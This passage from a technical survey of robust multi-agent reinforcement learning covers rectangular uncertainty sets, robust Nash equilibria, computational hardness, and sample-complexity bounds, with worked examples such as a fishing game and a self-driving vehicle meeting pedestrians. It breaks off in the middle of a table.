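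The return from step h onwards is the reward at step h plus the return from step h + 1. Under rectangularity, the worst continuation remains available whichever distribution the adversary picks at step h. This lets the designer calculate in the order the proof requires, first computing the value of the worst continuation and storing it as V_{h+1}, then searching for the worst distribution at step h. If the adversary's choices at different steps were linked, the worst distribution at step h might rule out the worst continuation, and one stored number per state would no longer be enough.

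The drawback is that the adversary can combine worst cases that never occur together. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each blue or green. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. Suppose any split between blue and green is possible, and an agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red. The ticket is worth exactly 1/3 whatever the split, because a third of the balls are red.

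The robust Bellman equation instead gives 1/9, the product of two worst cases. After the announcement "not green", red is least likely if all 60 uncertain balls are blue, and the ticket is then worth 1/3. Before the announcement, "not green" is least likely if all 60 are green, and its probability is then also 1/3. For both worst cases to occur, the same 60 balls would have to be green at the first step and blue at the second.

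A rectangular set that contains every realistic environment still gives a valid certificate, because adding environments can only lower the minimum. The ticket is worth at least 1/9, but an agent that relies on this figure would sell the ticket for 0.2 and lose 0.13 on average. The same effect can make the robust policy much too cautious when many states share one source of uncertainty, such as the wetness of a warehouse floor.

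Rectangularity is more plausible when the sources of uncertainty at different times are independent. Iyengar compares two routing problems with uncertain delays. By the time a car returns to the same junction, traffic may well have changed, so it is reasonable to let the adversary choose again, but a data packet can return to the same node so quickly that the delays are still the same. However, if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, an adversary that must fix the transition probabilities once can do as much harm as one that may change them at every visit. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines more generally how the problem with a fixed environment relates to the one in which an adversary moves at every step.

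Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in that state may be linked. Goyal and Grand-Clément go further and let a small number of shared factors determine the transitions in all states. This permits some realistic links between states without allowing fully general uncertainty sets, for which the problem is intractable.

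### From one agent to a game

The extension to games began in 2006, when Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed robust games, which are played once. The players know only the range in which their payoffs lie, and each judges a strategy by its worst payoff in that range. Unlike players in a standard game of incomplete information, they do not need to agree on probabilities for the possible payoffs. Kardeş and colleagues extended the idea to games with many steps in 2011 and proved that equilibria exist. Zhang and colleagues brought it to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credits them with a definition of robust Nash equilibrium and a learning algorithm that converges under certain conditions.

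In the version that Shi and colleagues use, each agent i has its own uncertainty set 𝒰ᵢ around a shared nominal model. The sets can differ in size, so a cautious agent can guard against larger changes than a bold one. Each agent judges a joint policy π by its floor, the lowest return it could receive anywhere in its own set:

$$F_i(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_i}R_i(\pi,P).$$

A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which no agent can raise its own floor by changing its policy alone:

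$$F_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;\ge\;F_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i'.$$

When the uncertainty sets are rectangular for each state and joint action, the floors follow a Bellman equation of their own:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_i(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Here a is the joint action of all the agents. A game with n agents also has n adversaries, one for each agent, and they may choose different environments.

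A designer can again find an equilibrium by working backwards. At the last step, the rewards in each state form an ordinary payoff table, and the designer finds an equilibrium of that table. At the step before, the designer adds each agent's worst-case continuation value to its reward for every joint action and solves the resulting table, and so on back to the start. Every finite payoff table has a Nash equilibrium, so every table in this procedure can be solved. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that equilibria also exist for s-rectangular sets if the sets are closed and convex and the uncertain rewards meet some further conditions, which fixed, bounded ranges of rewards do.

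### The fishing game

In the fishing game of Shi and colleagues, the two cities differ only in p, the probability that the fisherman is punished in a round when he fishes illegally. His payoff is −1 in a round of legal fishing. In a round of illegal fishing, it is −20 if he is punished and 0 otherwise, which averages −20p. The two choices are therefore equally good at p = 0.05.

The officer chooses whether to patrol. The officer gets 1 for staying in, whatever the fisherman does. For patrolling, the officer gets 0 if the fisherman obeys the law and 3 − 2p on average if he breaks it. The game is artificial in several ways; for example, patrols do not affect the chance of punishment.

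| | City A (p = 0.049) | City B (p = 0.051) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisherman's payoff from legal fishing | −1 | −1 |
| Fisherman's payoff from illegal fishing | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| Ordinary Nash equilibrium | illegal fishing, patrol | legal fishing, no patrol |
| Fisherman's worst payoff from illegal fishing if p may be off by 0.005 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Robust Nash equilibrium | legal fishing, no patrol | legal fishing, no patrol |

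In city A, the fisherman breaks the law in every round and loses his licence after about 2,040 rounds on average. In city B, he is never punished. In the robust version, each player allows for an error of 0.005 in p. Illegal fishing then looks worse than legal fishing in both cities, so both have the same robust equilibrium and the fisherman keeps his licence.

Although the outcome changes dramatically, the payoffs change little. Losing the licence does not lower the fisherman's payoffs in the model, which are the same after the hundredth punishment as before it. If he uses city A's policy in city B, he loses 0.02 a round. So the example does not show that a small error in the model must lead to a large loss.

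The robust version still has a tipping point. The fisherman compares −1 with −20(p + 0.005), so he switches at p = 0.045 instead of 0.05. Two cities with p = 0.044 and p = 0.046 would both have illegal fishing in the ordinary equilibrium, but only the first would have it in the robust equilibrium. In this game, robustness makes the fisherman more cautious, but his choice is no less sensitive to the estimate of p.

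The example also falls outside the theory of Shi and colleagues, as they point out. One parameter affects every state at once, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and p enters the rewards as well as the dynamics. Since the players' payoffs don't depend on the number of past punishments, only the uncertainty about rewards affects their choices.

### What a robust Nash equilibrium guarantees

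A robust Nash equilibrium gives each agent two guarantees, provided the other agents keep to their policies. The agent's expected return will be at least its worst-case value over the agent's uncertainty set, as long as the real environment lies in that set, and no other policy would give the agent a higher worst-case value. Neither guarantee holds if another agent changes its policy, and protecting against such changes requires a different kind of uncertainty set. When agents' sets differ in size, a shift may stay within one agent's larger set but fall outside another's smaller one, so only the first agent keeps its guaranteed minimum return.

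A robust equilibrium may stop being an equilibrium once the agents learn which environment they are in. Suppose the players in city A use the robust equilibrium and then discover that p is 0.044. Illegal fishing now costs the fisherman 0.88 a round instead of 1, so he starts breaking the law and the officer starts to patrol. A stronger concept, the ex post equilibrium, rules this out. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) defines it as a set of policies, one for each player, that remains a Nash equilibrium for every possible value of the uncertain parameters. The fishing game has no such equilibrium for the range around city A, because the unique equilibrium when p is below 0.05 differs from the one when p is above it.

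An agent that learns the true environment can gain at most w by deviating alone from the equilibrium, where w is the largest difference between its best and worst returns under any one joint policy, across all environments in its set. At the equilibrium, the agent receives at least its floor. Any deviation has a floor no higher than that, and its actual return exceeds its own floor by at most w. In city A, w is 0.2 a round for the fisherman, and the most he can gain is 0.12. *Robust games* (Radi, 2017) similarly connects robust equilibria to approximate Nash equilibria of the game without uncertainty, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

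A robust equilibrium can also leave the group much worse off than it could be. In city A, the robust equilibrium gives the fisherman −1 and the officer 1, a total of 0 a round. Both players do better in the ordinary equilibrium, which gives them −0.98 and 2.902, a total of 1.922. The sum of the agents' floors is a lower bound on the total return in any environment that belongs to every agent's set, but it isn't guaranteed to be close to the best total the agents could achieve together. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, which is a robust equilibrium with every radius set to zero, has no such guarantee either.

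If a game has several robust equilibria, the theory does not determine which one the agents will play. At the crossing with two drivers, a driver who goes while the other stops receives a payoff of 1. Suppose this payoff is uncertain and may be as low as 0.5. There are still two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other stops. If the drivers trained in separate runs and each learned the equilibrium in which it goes first, they will crash and lose 100 each. Neither driver's guaranteed minimum payoff applies, because it depends on the other driver stopping.

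Finally, different agents may have different worst-case environments. For example, suppose an ice-cream stall and a café share ten customers a day, who all go to the stall on dry days and to the café on rainy ones. If the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%, each business is guaranteed an average of at least three customers a day. The stall's worst case is a 70% chance of rain, and the café's is 30%. The guaranteed averages add up to six, although the businesses serve ten customers between them whatever the chance of rain. A designer who tests the whole system in one "worst" environment will therefore miss the worst case of at least one business.

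### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

Robust equilibria are also harder to compute when the players have different worst cases. Linear programming efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But if each player guards against a different environment, their worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero.

McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with one state, one step and uncertainty only about rewards. PPAD-hard means, roughly, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. Such an equilibrium always exists, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

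Their proof represents an arbitrary game as a robust zero-sum game. In the crossing example, we first subtract 1 from all the column driver's payoffs, which changes none of the driver's choices. We then choose nominal payoffs that add up to zero in each cell and let the uncertainty sets extend down to the payoffs of the original game.

| Row driver, column driver | Row: nominal | Row: worst case | Column: nominal | Column: worst case |
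|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Stop, Go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go, Stop | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Go, Go | 0 | −100 | 0 | −101 |

The nominal columns describe a simple zero-sum game. Robust players look only at the worst-case columns, which describe the original crossing with its three equilibria. The same construction works for any two-player game, after subtracting a large enough constant from one player's payoffs. A fast general method for solving robust zero-sum games would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly in any two-player game.

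Uncertain dynamics cause the same difficulty, even in games with two states and two steps. McMahan and colleagues show this by replacing an uncertain reward with an uncertain transition to a good or bad second state. The uncertainty sets in both proofs are rectangular for each state and joint action, the most restrictive form of rectangularity. Such sets keep the problem manageable for one agent but not for two.

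These results concern the hardest games in each class, so a particular robust game may still be easy to solve, as the fishing game is. McMahan and colleagues identify a useful group of games for which fast methods exist.

### Robust games as regularised games

The method starts from a link between robustness and regularisation. A regularised game subtracts from each agent's payoff a penalty that depends on how the agents choose their actions. Developers often add such penalties to stabilise training or encourage exploration. For example, entropy regularisation favours policies that spread probability over many actions.

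When the rewards in a game played once are uncertain, an agent's floor is its nominal expected reward minus the largest reduction that its uncertainty set allows:

$$F_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_i(a)\big]-\Omega_i(\pi).$$

If a regularised game uses this Ωᵢ as its penalty, each agent's payoff from any joint policy is the same as in the robust game. The robust Nash equilibria of the robust game are therefore the ordinary Nash equilibria of the regularised game. McMahan and colleagues extend this result to games with many steps by applying it at each state, working backwards from the final step.

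The penalty depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose that, for each action of the other player, the adversary can reduce the agent's rewards by different amounts for its different actions, provided that the squares of these reductions add up to no more than 1. An agent that always takes the same action can lose 1. If it splits its play evenly between two actions, the adversary has to divide its budget and the agent loses at most 0.71. With four actions, it loses at most 0.5. The penalty is the length of the agent's own probability vector,

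$$\Omega_i(\pi)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)^2},$$

so a robust agent has a reason to randomise. If the adversary could instead reduce the reward for every joint action by up to 1 independently, the agent would lose 1 whatever it did. The penalty would be constant, and the robust agent would behave exactly like an ordinary one.

The equivalence helps to explain why regularised training often produces more robust agents. The strength of the penalty sets the size of the uncertainty set, so a developer who tunes the penalty for faster training also chooses a level of protection, perhaps without realising it. With entropy regularisation, the uncertainty set changes with the agents' policies, so the guarantee does not cover a fixed range of rewards that the designer could specify in advance.

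For two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards, McMahan and colleagues prove that computation is fast when each agent's penalty splits into two separate parts, one that depends only on its own policy and one that depends only on the other's. An agent cannot change the second part, so it has no effect on the agent's best response and can be dropped. What remains is

$$\max_{\pi_1}\,\min_{\pi_2}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)\big]-\Omega_1(\pi_1)+\Omega_2(\pi_2)\Big\},$$

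where r is the first player's nominal reward. This is a zero-sum game again, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. The set with a shared budget passes the test, because its penalty depends only on the agent's own policy. So do the sets that match entropy regularisation. The disguised crossing game fails, because the row driver's penalty is 100 times the probability that both drivers go. That is a product of the two policies, which no sum of separate parts can reproduce.

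A game with uncertain dynamics also has an equivalent regularised game, but the penalty in that game depends on the values of later states as well as on the policies. In the warehouse example, the penalty for the shortcut is the radius times the gap between the best and worst outcomes, or 0.1 × 10 = 1. The proof of fast computation covers uncertain rewards but does not extend to uncertain dynamics.

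Designers can avoid the hardness result by accepting a weaker solution, the robust coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint recommendation under which no agent can raise its worst-case payoff by deciding in advance to ignore it. Shi and colleagues note that, once the worst-case continuations are known, linear programming can find such an equilibrium at each step in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But the table can be enormous because it needs an entry for every joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state.

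## How much data a robust equilibrium needs

Working backwards to a robust equilibrium requires the nominal model, which the designer usually has to estimate from samples. Each sample consists of a state, the agents' joint action, and the next state. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of samples sufficient for it to return an approximate equilibrium with high probability. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can raise its floor, its worst-case expected return, by more than a chosen error ε if it deviates alone.

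Most of the theory assumes a simulator that the designer can query any number of times. The designer picks any state and joint action, and the simulator draws a next state from the nominal model. The designer can therefore learn about a state without first having to reach it, which is not possible on real roads or in real warehouses.

Even with such a simulator, the number of joint actions is a problem because it is the product of the number of actions each agent has. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125 and ten have 9,765,625. Sampling each joint action 100 times would take nearly a billion queries per state for ten agents. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of multiagency.

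### Sampling every joint action

The fishing game paper by Shi and colleagues also presents the algorithm DR-NVI, which has this data requirement. DR-NVI queries the simulator the same number of times for each combination of step, state and joint action, and uses the observed frequencies as its nominal model. It then works backwards through the payoff tables as usual.

Each entry in these tables needs a worst-case value for the next step. For a total variation ball of radius ρ around the estimated distribution P̂, duality reduces the search for the worst case to a single number α:

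$$\min_{Q:\,TV(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[V]=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\min(V,\alpha)\big]-\rho\,\big(\alpha-\min_{s}V(s)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here V is the value of each next state, and α lies between the lowest and highest of these values. For the warehouse robot's shortcut, with outcomes worth 10, 4 and 0 and a radius of 0.1, the best α is 10. The formula gives 8.6 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.6, the same worst case as before.

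Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps and Aᵢ the number of actions of agent i, with every reward between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, DR-NVI needs at most

$$\frac{S\,H^3 D\,\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad D=\min\{H,\,1/\rho_{\min}\}$$

samples, where ρ_min is the smallest radius of any agent. An earlier bound by Blanchet and colleagues grew with the cube of the number of joint actions and the fourth power of the number of states.

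The DR-NVI bound falls as the radius grows. A larger radius lets the adversary move more probability to the worst state at every step, which narrows the gap between the best and worst continuation values, and an average over a narrower range takes fewer samples to estimate. Wang bounds this gap by 1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + …, with one term for each remaining step. For ten steps and a radius of 0.2, the gap is at most about 4.5, compared with 10 when the radius is zero.

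Shi and colleagues also prove that if the designer fixes the samples in advance, any algorithm needs at least about S H³ D max Aᵢ / ε² samples to succeed on every game. This lower bound matches the upper bound except in how it depends on the number of actions. For ten agents with five actions each, the factor that depends on actions is 9,765,625 in the upper bound and 5 in the lower bound.

### Why robustness blocks the usual shortcut

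Algorithms for ordinary games can avoid the product by letting each agent treat the others as part of its environment. The agent picks an action, the others draw theirs at random from their current strategies, and the next state is a fair sample of what the agent's action leads to on average, so the algorithm doesn't have to estimate the effect of each joint action separately. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of an ordinary game with about S H⁴ ΣAᵢ / ε² samples. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum ΣAᵢ is 50.

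Learning a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples even without robustness, so the results that avoid exponential sample sizes are for coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker concept.

Wang shows with a small example why the shortcut fails for total variation balls. Suppose there are two possible next states, worth 0 and 1, and the radius is 1/2. The other agents choose between two joint actions with equal probability. One action always leads to the state worth 0, and the other always leads to the state worth 1.

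| | Probability of the state worth 1 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Others choose the first joint action | 0 | 0 |
| Others choose the second joint action | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two worst cases | | 1/4 |
| Worst case of the averaged probabilities | 1/2 | 0 |

The robust game uses the average of the worst cases, which is 1/4. An agent that pools its samples over the others' actions sees each state half the time and would calculate a worst case of 0. The figures differ because the first joint action already leads to the worse state, so the adversary's budget for that action has no effect. Pooling lets the adversary use that budget on the second joint action.

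Keeping the joint actions separate doesn't help either if the agent takes only one sample at a time. Suppose it assigns an estimate to each next state it might observe. To be right for the two joint actions with certain outcomes, it must assign 0 to the worse state and 1/2 to the better one. If a third joint action led to each state half the time, these estimates would average 1/4, but the correct worst-case value would be 0. So no rule based on one next state can be correct on average for all three joint actions.

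### Changing the uncertainty set

One way to recover the shortcut is to choose a set for which the average of the worst cases equals the worst case of the average. Jiao and Li use contamination sets, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − θ and the adversary chooses it with probability θ. The worst-case value of a joint action is then

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]+\theta\min_{s}V(s),$$

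which depends linearly on the nominal probabilities P. In the two-state example with θ = 1/2, both orders of calculation give 1/4.

The simpler formula gives less protection. A contamination set removes the same fraction of probability from every outcome, while the adversary in a total variation ball can take the whole amount from the best outcome. In the shortcut example, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 includes environments in which only 70% of deliveries are on time, which gives a floor of 7.6. Contamination at a level of 0.1 covers only environments in which at least 72% are on time, so its floor is 7.74.

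In their work on the curse of multiagency, Shi and colleagues keep total variation but move the centre of the ball. For each of an agent's actions, they average the nominal probabilities over what the other agents would do, then draw one ball around that average. This ball, which they call a fictitious uncertainty set, gives a worst case of 0 in the two-state example. They motivate the change with findings in behavioural economics that people facing uncertain opponents tend to form an expectation first and then apply caution to it.

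With fictitious sets, querying the simulator with randomly drawn opponents again provides the right kind of data. At the same radius, the adversary is at least as powerful as before, since it can shift its budget between the other agents' actions. But the set now depends on the policies being learned, because the centres of the other agents' balls move when one agent changes its policy. A designer therefore cannot list in advance the environments the set covers.

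### Learning from batches

Wang's algorithm avoids the product of action sets and leaves the uncertainty set unchanged. It takes a batch of samples for a single joint action instead of just one. The worst case calculated from n samples is still slightly wrong on average, but the average error is at most the range of the continuation values divided by 2√n, regardless of the number of states. In the two-state example, a batch of 100 samples from the evenly split joint action gives an average estimate of about 0.02 instead of 0, which is within the maximum error of 0.05.

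The algorithm works backwards from the final step, where the known rewards form an ordinary game. At each earlier step and state, the agents play many practice rounds. In each round:

1. Each agent draws an action from its current strategy.
2. The simulator produces n next states for the resulting joint action.
3. Each agent uses this shared batch to calculate its own worst case, with its own radius and continuation values.
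4. Each agent lowers the weight of the action it just played, by more if the result was poor or if it rarely plays that action.

After enough rounds, no agent could have done much better on average by sticking to one fixed action. The recommended policy is therefore to pick a practice round at random and have the agents draw actions from the strategies they held in that round. This mixture is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium for that state. The average payoffs become the continuation values for the step before.

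The data requirement is at most

$$\frac{S\,A_*\,H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

up to constants and logarithms, where A_* is the largest number of actions of any one agent. The number of agents enters only through a logarithm. However, the number of rounds and the size of each batch both grow with 1/ε², so halving the error takes sixteen times as many samples, compared with four times for DR-NVI.

### When the new bound is smaller

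The table compares the four results for a game with ten steps, five actions per agent and an error of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return. Every radius and the contamination level are 0.2, so D = 5. The last two columns ignore constants and logarithms.

| Source | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Bound | Per state, five agents | Per state, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (DR-NVI) | Total variation ball for each joint action | Nash or coarse correlated | S H³ D ∏Aᵢ / ε² | 15.6 million | 48.8 billion |
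| Jiao and Li | Contamination set for each joint action | Coarse correlated | S H³ D ΣAᵢ / ε² | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| Shi and colleagues (fictitious sets) | Total variation ball around an average over the others' actions | Coarse correlated | S H⁶ D ΣAᵢ / ε⁴ | 125 million | 250 million |
| Wang | Total variation ball for each joint action | Coarse correlated | S A_* H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴ | 312.5 million | 312.5 million |

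Only DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm solve the same problem. The small numbers for contamination sets, for instance, belong to a weaker form of protection. Wang's bound is lower than DR-NVI's when

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and the right-hand side here is 100 × 125 = 12,500. With five agents, the left-hand side is 625, and DR-NVI's bound is 20 times smaller. With ten agents it is 1,953,125, and Wang's bound is about 156 times smaller. The switch comes at seven agents. Higher accuracy favours DR-NVI: for an error of 0.1, Wang's advantage with ten agents shrinks to a factor of about 1.6, and for an error of 0.05 it disappears.

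The ignored constants are large. Wang specifies the algorithm's settings exactly, and for ten agents, 100 states and 95% confidence, the first step alone takes about 161 million practice rounds in each state, with 7,496 samples per round. The total over all ten steps is about 4.9 trillion samples per state, nearly 16,000 times the figure in the table. Shi and colleagues leave the constant for DR-NVI unspecified, so the theorems don't show which algorithm needs fewer samples for ten agents. Each additional agent multiplies DR-NVI's bound by five but barely changes Wang's, so Wang's must be smaller once there are enough agents.

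### Learning by interaction

Without a simulator, agents have to learn from episodes in the training environment. The environment chooses where each episode starts, and the agents see only the states their actions lead to. Researchers measure progress by regret. For each episode, they take the most that any agent could have raised its worst-case return by deviating alone, then sum these amounts over K episodes. If the total grows more slowly than K, the average gain from deviating shrinks towards zero and the agents approach a robust equilibrium.

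When the uncertainty set is a total variation ball, agents may be unable to learn a robust equilibrium from any amount of training data. Suppose a warehouse never floods during training, but the uncertainty set allows a 20% chance of a flood. In a flood, each robot must choose among five exits, only one of which is safe. The robots' worst-case returns depend on this choice, but they have no data on which exit is safe, so they can only guess. A simulator avoids the problem because the designer can start it in the flooded state, although its model of the flood still has to be accurate.

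Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, prove that there is a game in which every learning algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\rho\,K\,\min\Big\{H,\;\prod_i A_i\Big\}.$$

The total gap grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so more training does not reduce the average gap. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) proves a similar result for two players. Lu and colleagues had already found the same obstacle for a single agent.

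To make learning possible, Farhat and colleagues assume that each agent has failure states, which it can never leave and where it earns nothing. Since rewards cannot be negative, no state is worse, and the agent need not visit failure to learn its value. The adversary can then do the most harm by moving probability from the best outcomes to failure. The remaining probability stays on transitions that occur in training, so the agents can learn about them from experience.

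Zheng and Lin defend a closely related assumption with the examples of soldiers, hospital patients and players of computer games, who may all reach a state from which they cannot continue. They also point out that adding an isolated failure state to a game doesn't change the best policy in the nominal environment. But the assumption limits what the agents learn. In the warehouse, a permanent breakdown would be at least as bad as any flood, so the robots would prepare for breakdowns without learning which exit to use in a flood. Their guaranteed minimum returns would still hold in any flood within the uncertainty set, because even a bad exit can't be worth less than zero.

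Under this assumption, Farhat and colleagues give an algorithm called MORNAVI. Before each episode, it estimates the nominal model from all the transitions seen so far. It then plans backwards, calculating an upper and a lower estimate of each agent's worst-case value under possible shifts in the environment. The gap between the estimates is wide for joint actions that the agents have rarely tried. The agents play an equilibrium of the game based on the upper estimates, which encourages them to try unfamiliar actions. The new data then narrow the gap.

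Up to constants and logarithms, MORNAVI's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{D\,H^2\,S\,K\prod_i A_i},$$

which grows with the square root of K. Turned into a number of samples, this matches DR-NVI's bound, so learning by interaction is no more expensive than using a simulator as long as the failure-state assumption holds. With ten agents, it still means tens of billions of samples per state in the example above.

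A KL ball never gives probability to a transition that the nominal model rules out, so it needs no failure states, but it also offers no protection against a flood that never happened in training. MORNAVI's sample bound for KL balls grows with 1/ρ² and contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for ten steps. Farhat and colleagues say that such exponential terms can be replaced by a factor of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

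Farhat and colleagues argue that the product of action sets may be unavoidable in robust games, since finding the worst case seems to require a model of every joint action. They prove that in some games, regret must grow at least as fast as √(K ∏Aᵢ), even when the shift leads to no new states. Their proof concerns Nash equilibria, for which exponential growth is expected in ordinary games too. Wang's result shows that, with a simulator, coarse correlated equilibria do not require a model of every joint action. It doesn't settle the question for learning by interaction, because agents without a simulator cannot return to the same state and repeat the same joint action thousands of times.

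An earlier online algorithm by Ma and colleagues avoids the product, but only for tiny uncertainty sets. According to Shi and colleagues' work on fictitious sets, the uncertainty sets' radius cannot exceed the larger of ε/(SH²) and p_min/H. With 100 states, ten steps, an error of 1 and a smallest transition probability of 1%, the limit is 0.001. The algorithm also needs an accurate estimate of the worst case from another source.

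*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) instead lets agents train in disturbed environments from inside the uncertainty set, as developers do when they configure a driving simulator to produce dangerous scenes. The agents can then experience disturbances such as a flood during training, so no failure-state assumption is needed. This requires the ability to create the worst disturbance for a given set of value estimates, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real road.

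### Learning from recorded data

Sometimes the agents cannot interact, and the designer has only a fixed set of logs. To find an equilibrium, the logs must include enough data on what happens when all agents follow the equilibrium policy and when one of them deviates. Without data on deviations, the designer can't tell whether an agent would gain by deviating.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) study this problem for two-player zero-sum games in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm adjusts its worst-case estimates with a penalty based on the data. They prove near-optimal guarantees for logs that cover only part of the game.

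Wang describes an extension of their method to more players. Its bound contains the sum of the action-set sizes, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how well the logs cover deviations. The sum grows much more slowly than the product of the sizes as agents are added, but Farhat and colleagues note that the coefficient itself contains that product if the logs sample all joint actions uniformly. With ten agents, uniform logs would include any particular joint action only about once in ten million visits to a state. Logs that concentrate on the equilibrium and single deviations from it can make the coefficient much smaller, but the designer would have to collect them before knowing the equilibrium.

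### From tables to features

All bounds with a factor S treat each state separately, so experience in one state provides no information about another. A robot with 30 on/off sensors has more than a billion possible states. Linear function approximation replaces the state-by-state table with a limited number of features, d, and assumes that transition probabilities and rewards depend linearly on them.

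For example, suppose every transition in the warehouse is a mixture of wet-floor and dry-floor behaviour. One state and joint action might have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and another 0.8 and 0.2. The agents know the weights but have to learn the two kinds of behaviour, and data from any part of the warehouse help them do so. In Zheng and Lin's version, the adversary disturbs each kind of behaviour within its own total variation ball, and this changes every transition according to that transition's weights. This captures some of the links between states that ordinary rectangular sets leave out.

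Zheng and Lin obtain a regret bound of about d H D √K, where d is the number of features, under their version of the failure-state assumption. The number of states no longer appears in the bound, and the state space can even be continuous. But the features describe joint actions, so representing an arbitrary table takes one feature for every combination of state and joint action. For 100 states and ten agents, that is 976,562,500 features. In this case d grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the bound still suffers from the curse of multiagency.

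Gai and Shi use fictitious uncertainty sets and give each agent features that depend on the state and its own action, but not on other agents' actions. Representing an arbitrary table with 100 states and five actions per agent then takes 500 features per agent. With a simulator and d features, the algorithm chooses at most d(d + 1)/2 combinations of state and own action for each agent, samples only those, and uses regression to extend the results to all other states. With 20 features, this is at most 210 combinations per agent, even if there are infinitely many states. The sample bound is H⁹d³/ε⁴, again up to constants and logarithms.

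For ten steps, 20 features and an error of 1, this comes to 8 trillion samples. For the table with 500 features, it comes to about 10¹⁷, whereas the same group's tabular algorithm with fictitious sets needs 25 billion. Linear features therefore save data only when a few of them describe the game accurately. Gai and Shi also require the linear relationship to hold for every policy that the other agents might follow, which is a strong condition if those agents can change the situation in very different ways.

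The theory applies less well to neural networks. A black-and-white image of only 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible states, so a tabular bound is too large to be useful. A network can still learn from such images because it treats similar ones alike. But it learns the relevant features during training, whereas the linear theorems assume that they are known and exact. If the learned features miss something that affects the next state, more samples will not remove the resulting error, and none of these bounds includes that error.

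## Guarding against what other agents may do

The robust equilibria described so far protect agents against uncertain dynamics, but not against other agents that depart from their policies.

An agent can take two extreme attitudes to this risk. In a Nash equilibrium, it trusts the others completely and plays its best response to exactly what they are supposed to do. With a security strategy, it doesn't trust them at all. It picks the strategy with the best worst-case payoff when the others may do anything:

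$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{\sigma}\;u_i(\pi_i,\sigma).$$

Here σ is any joint behaviour of the other agents, including behaviour that would ruin them, and uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff.

In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, both attitudes lead to the same strategies, because whatever helps the opponent hurts the agent. An exact Nash strategy for such a game is safe against every opponent. Trained programs only approximate one, however, so trained attackers can exploit their weaknesses in games such as Go. The two attitudes lead to different strategies when the agents' interests partly overlap.

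### The vehicle and the pedestrians

In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving vehicle approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. Dörfler, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) list the payoffs in a talk with the same title. The vehicle's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
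|---|---|---|
| **Maintain speed** | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| **Decelerate** | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| **Stop** | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. In the third, the vehicle decelerates 55% of the time and otherwise stops, while the family crosses 64% of the time, which gives the vehicle an expected payoff of 0 and the family −1.

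If both sides use security strategies, the vehicle stops because stopping never gives it less than 0, and the family waits because it could lose 100 by crossing. The family therefore does not cross, even though the vehicle has stopped.

No Nash equilibrium or pair of security strategies has the vehicle slow down while the family waits. Yet slowing down costs the vehicle little if the family does wait, and saves it a great deal if the family might not:

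| Chance that the family crosses | 0% | 3% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
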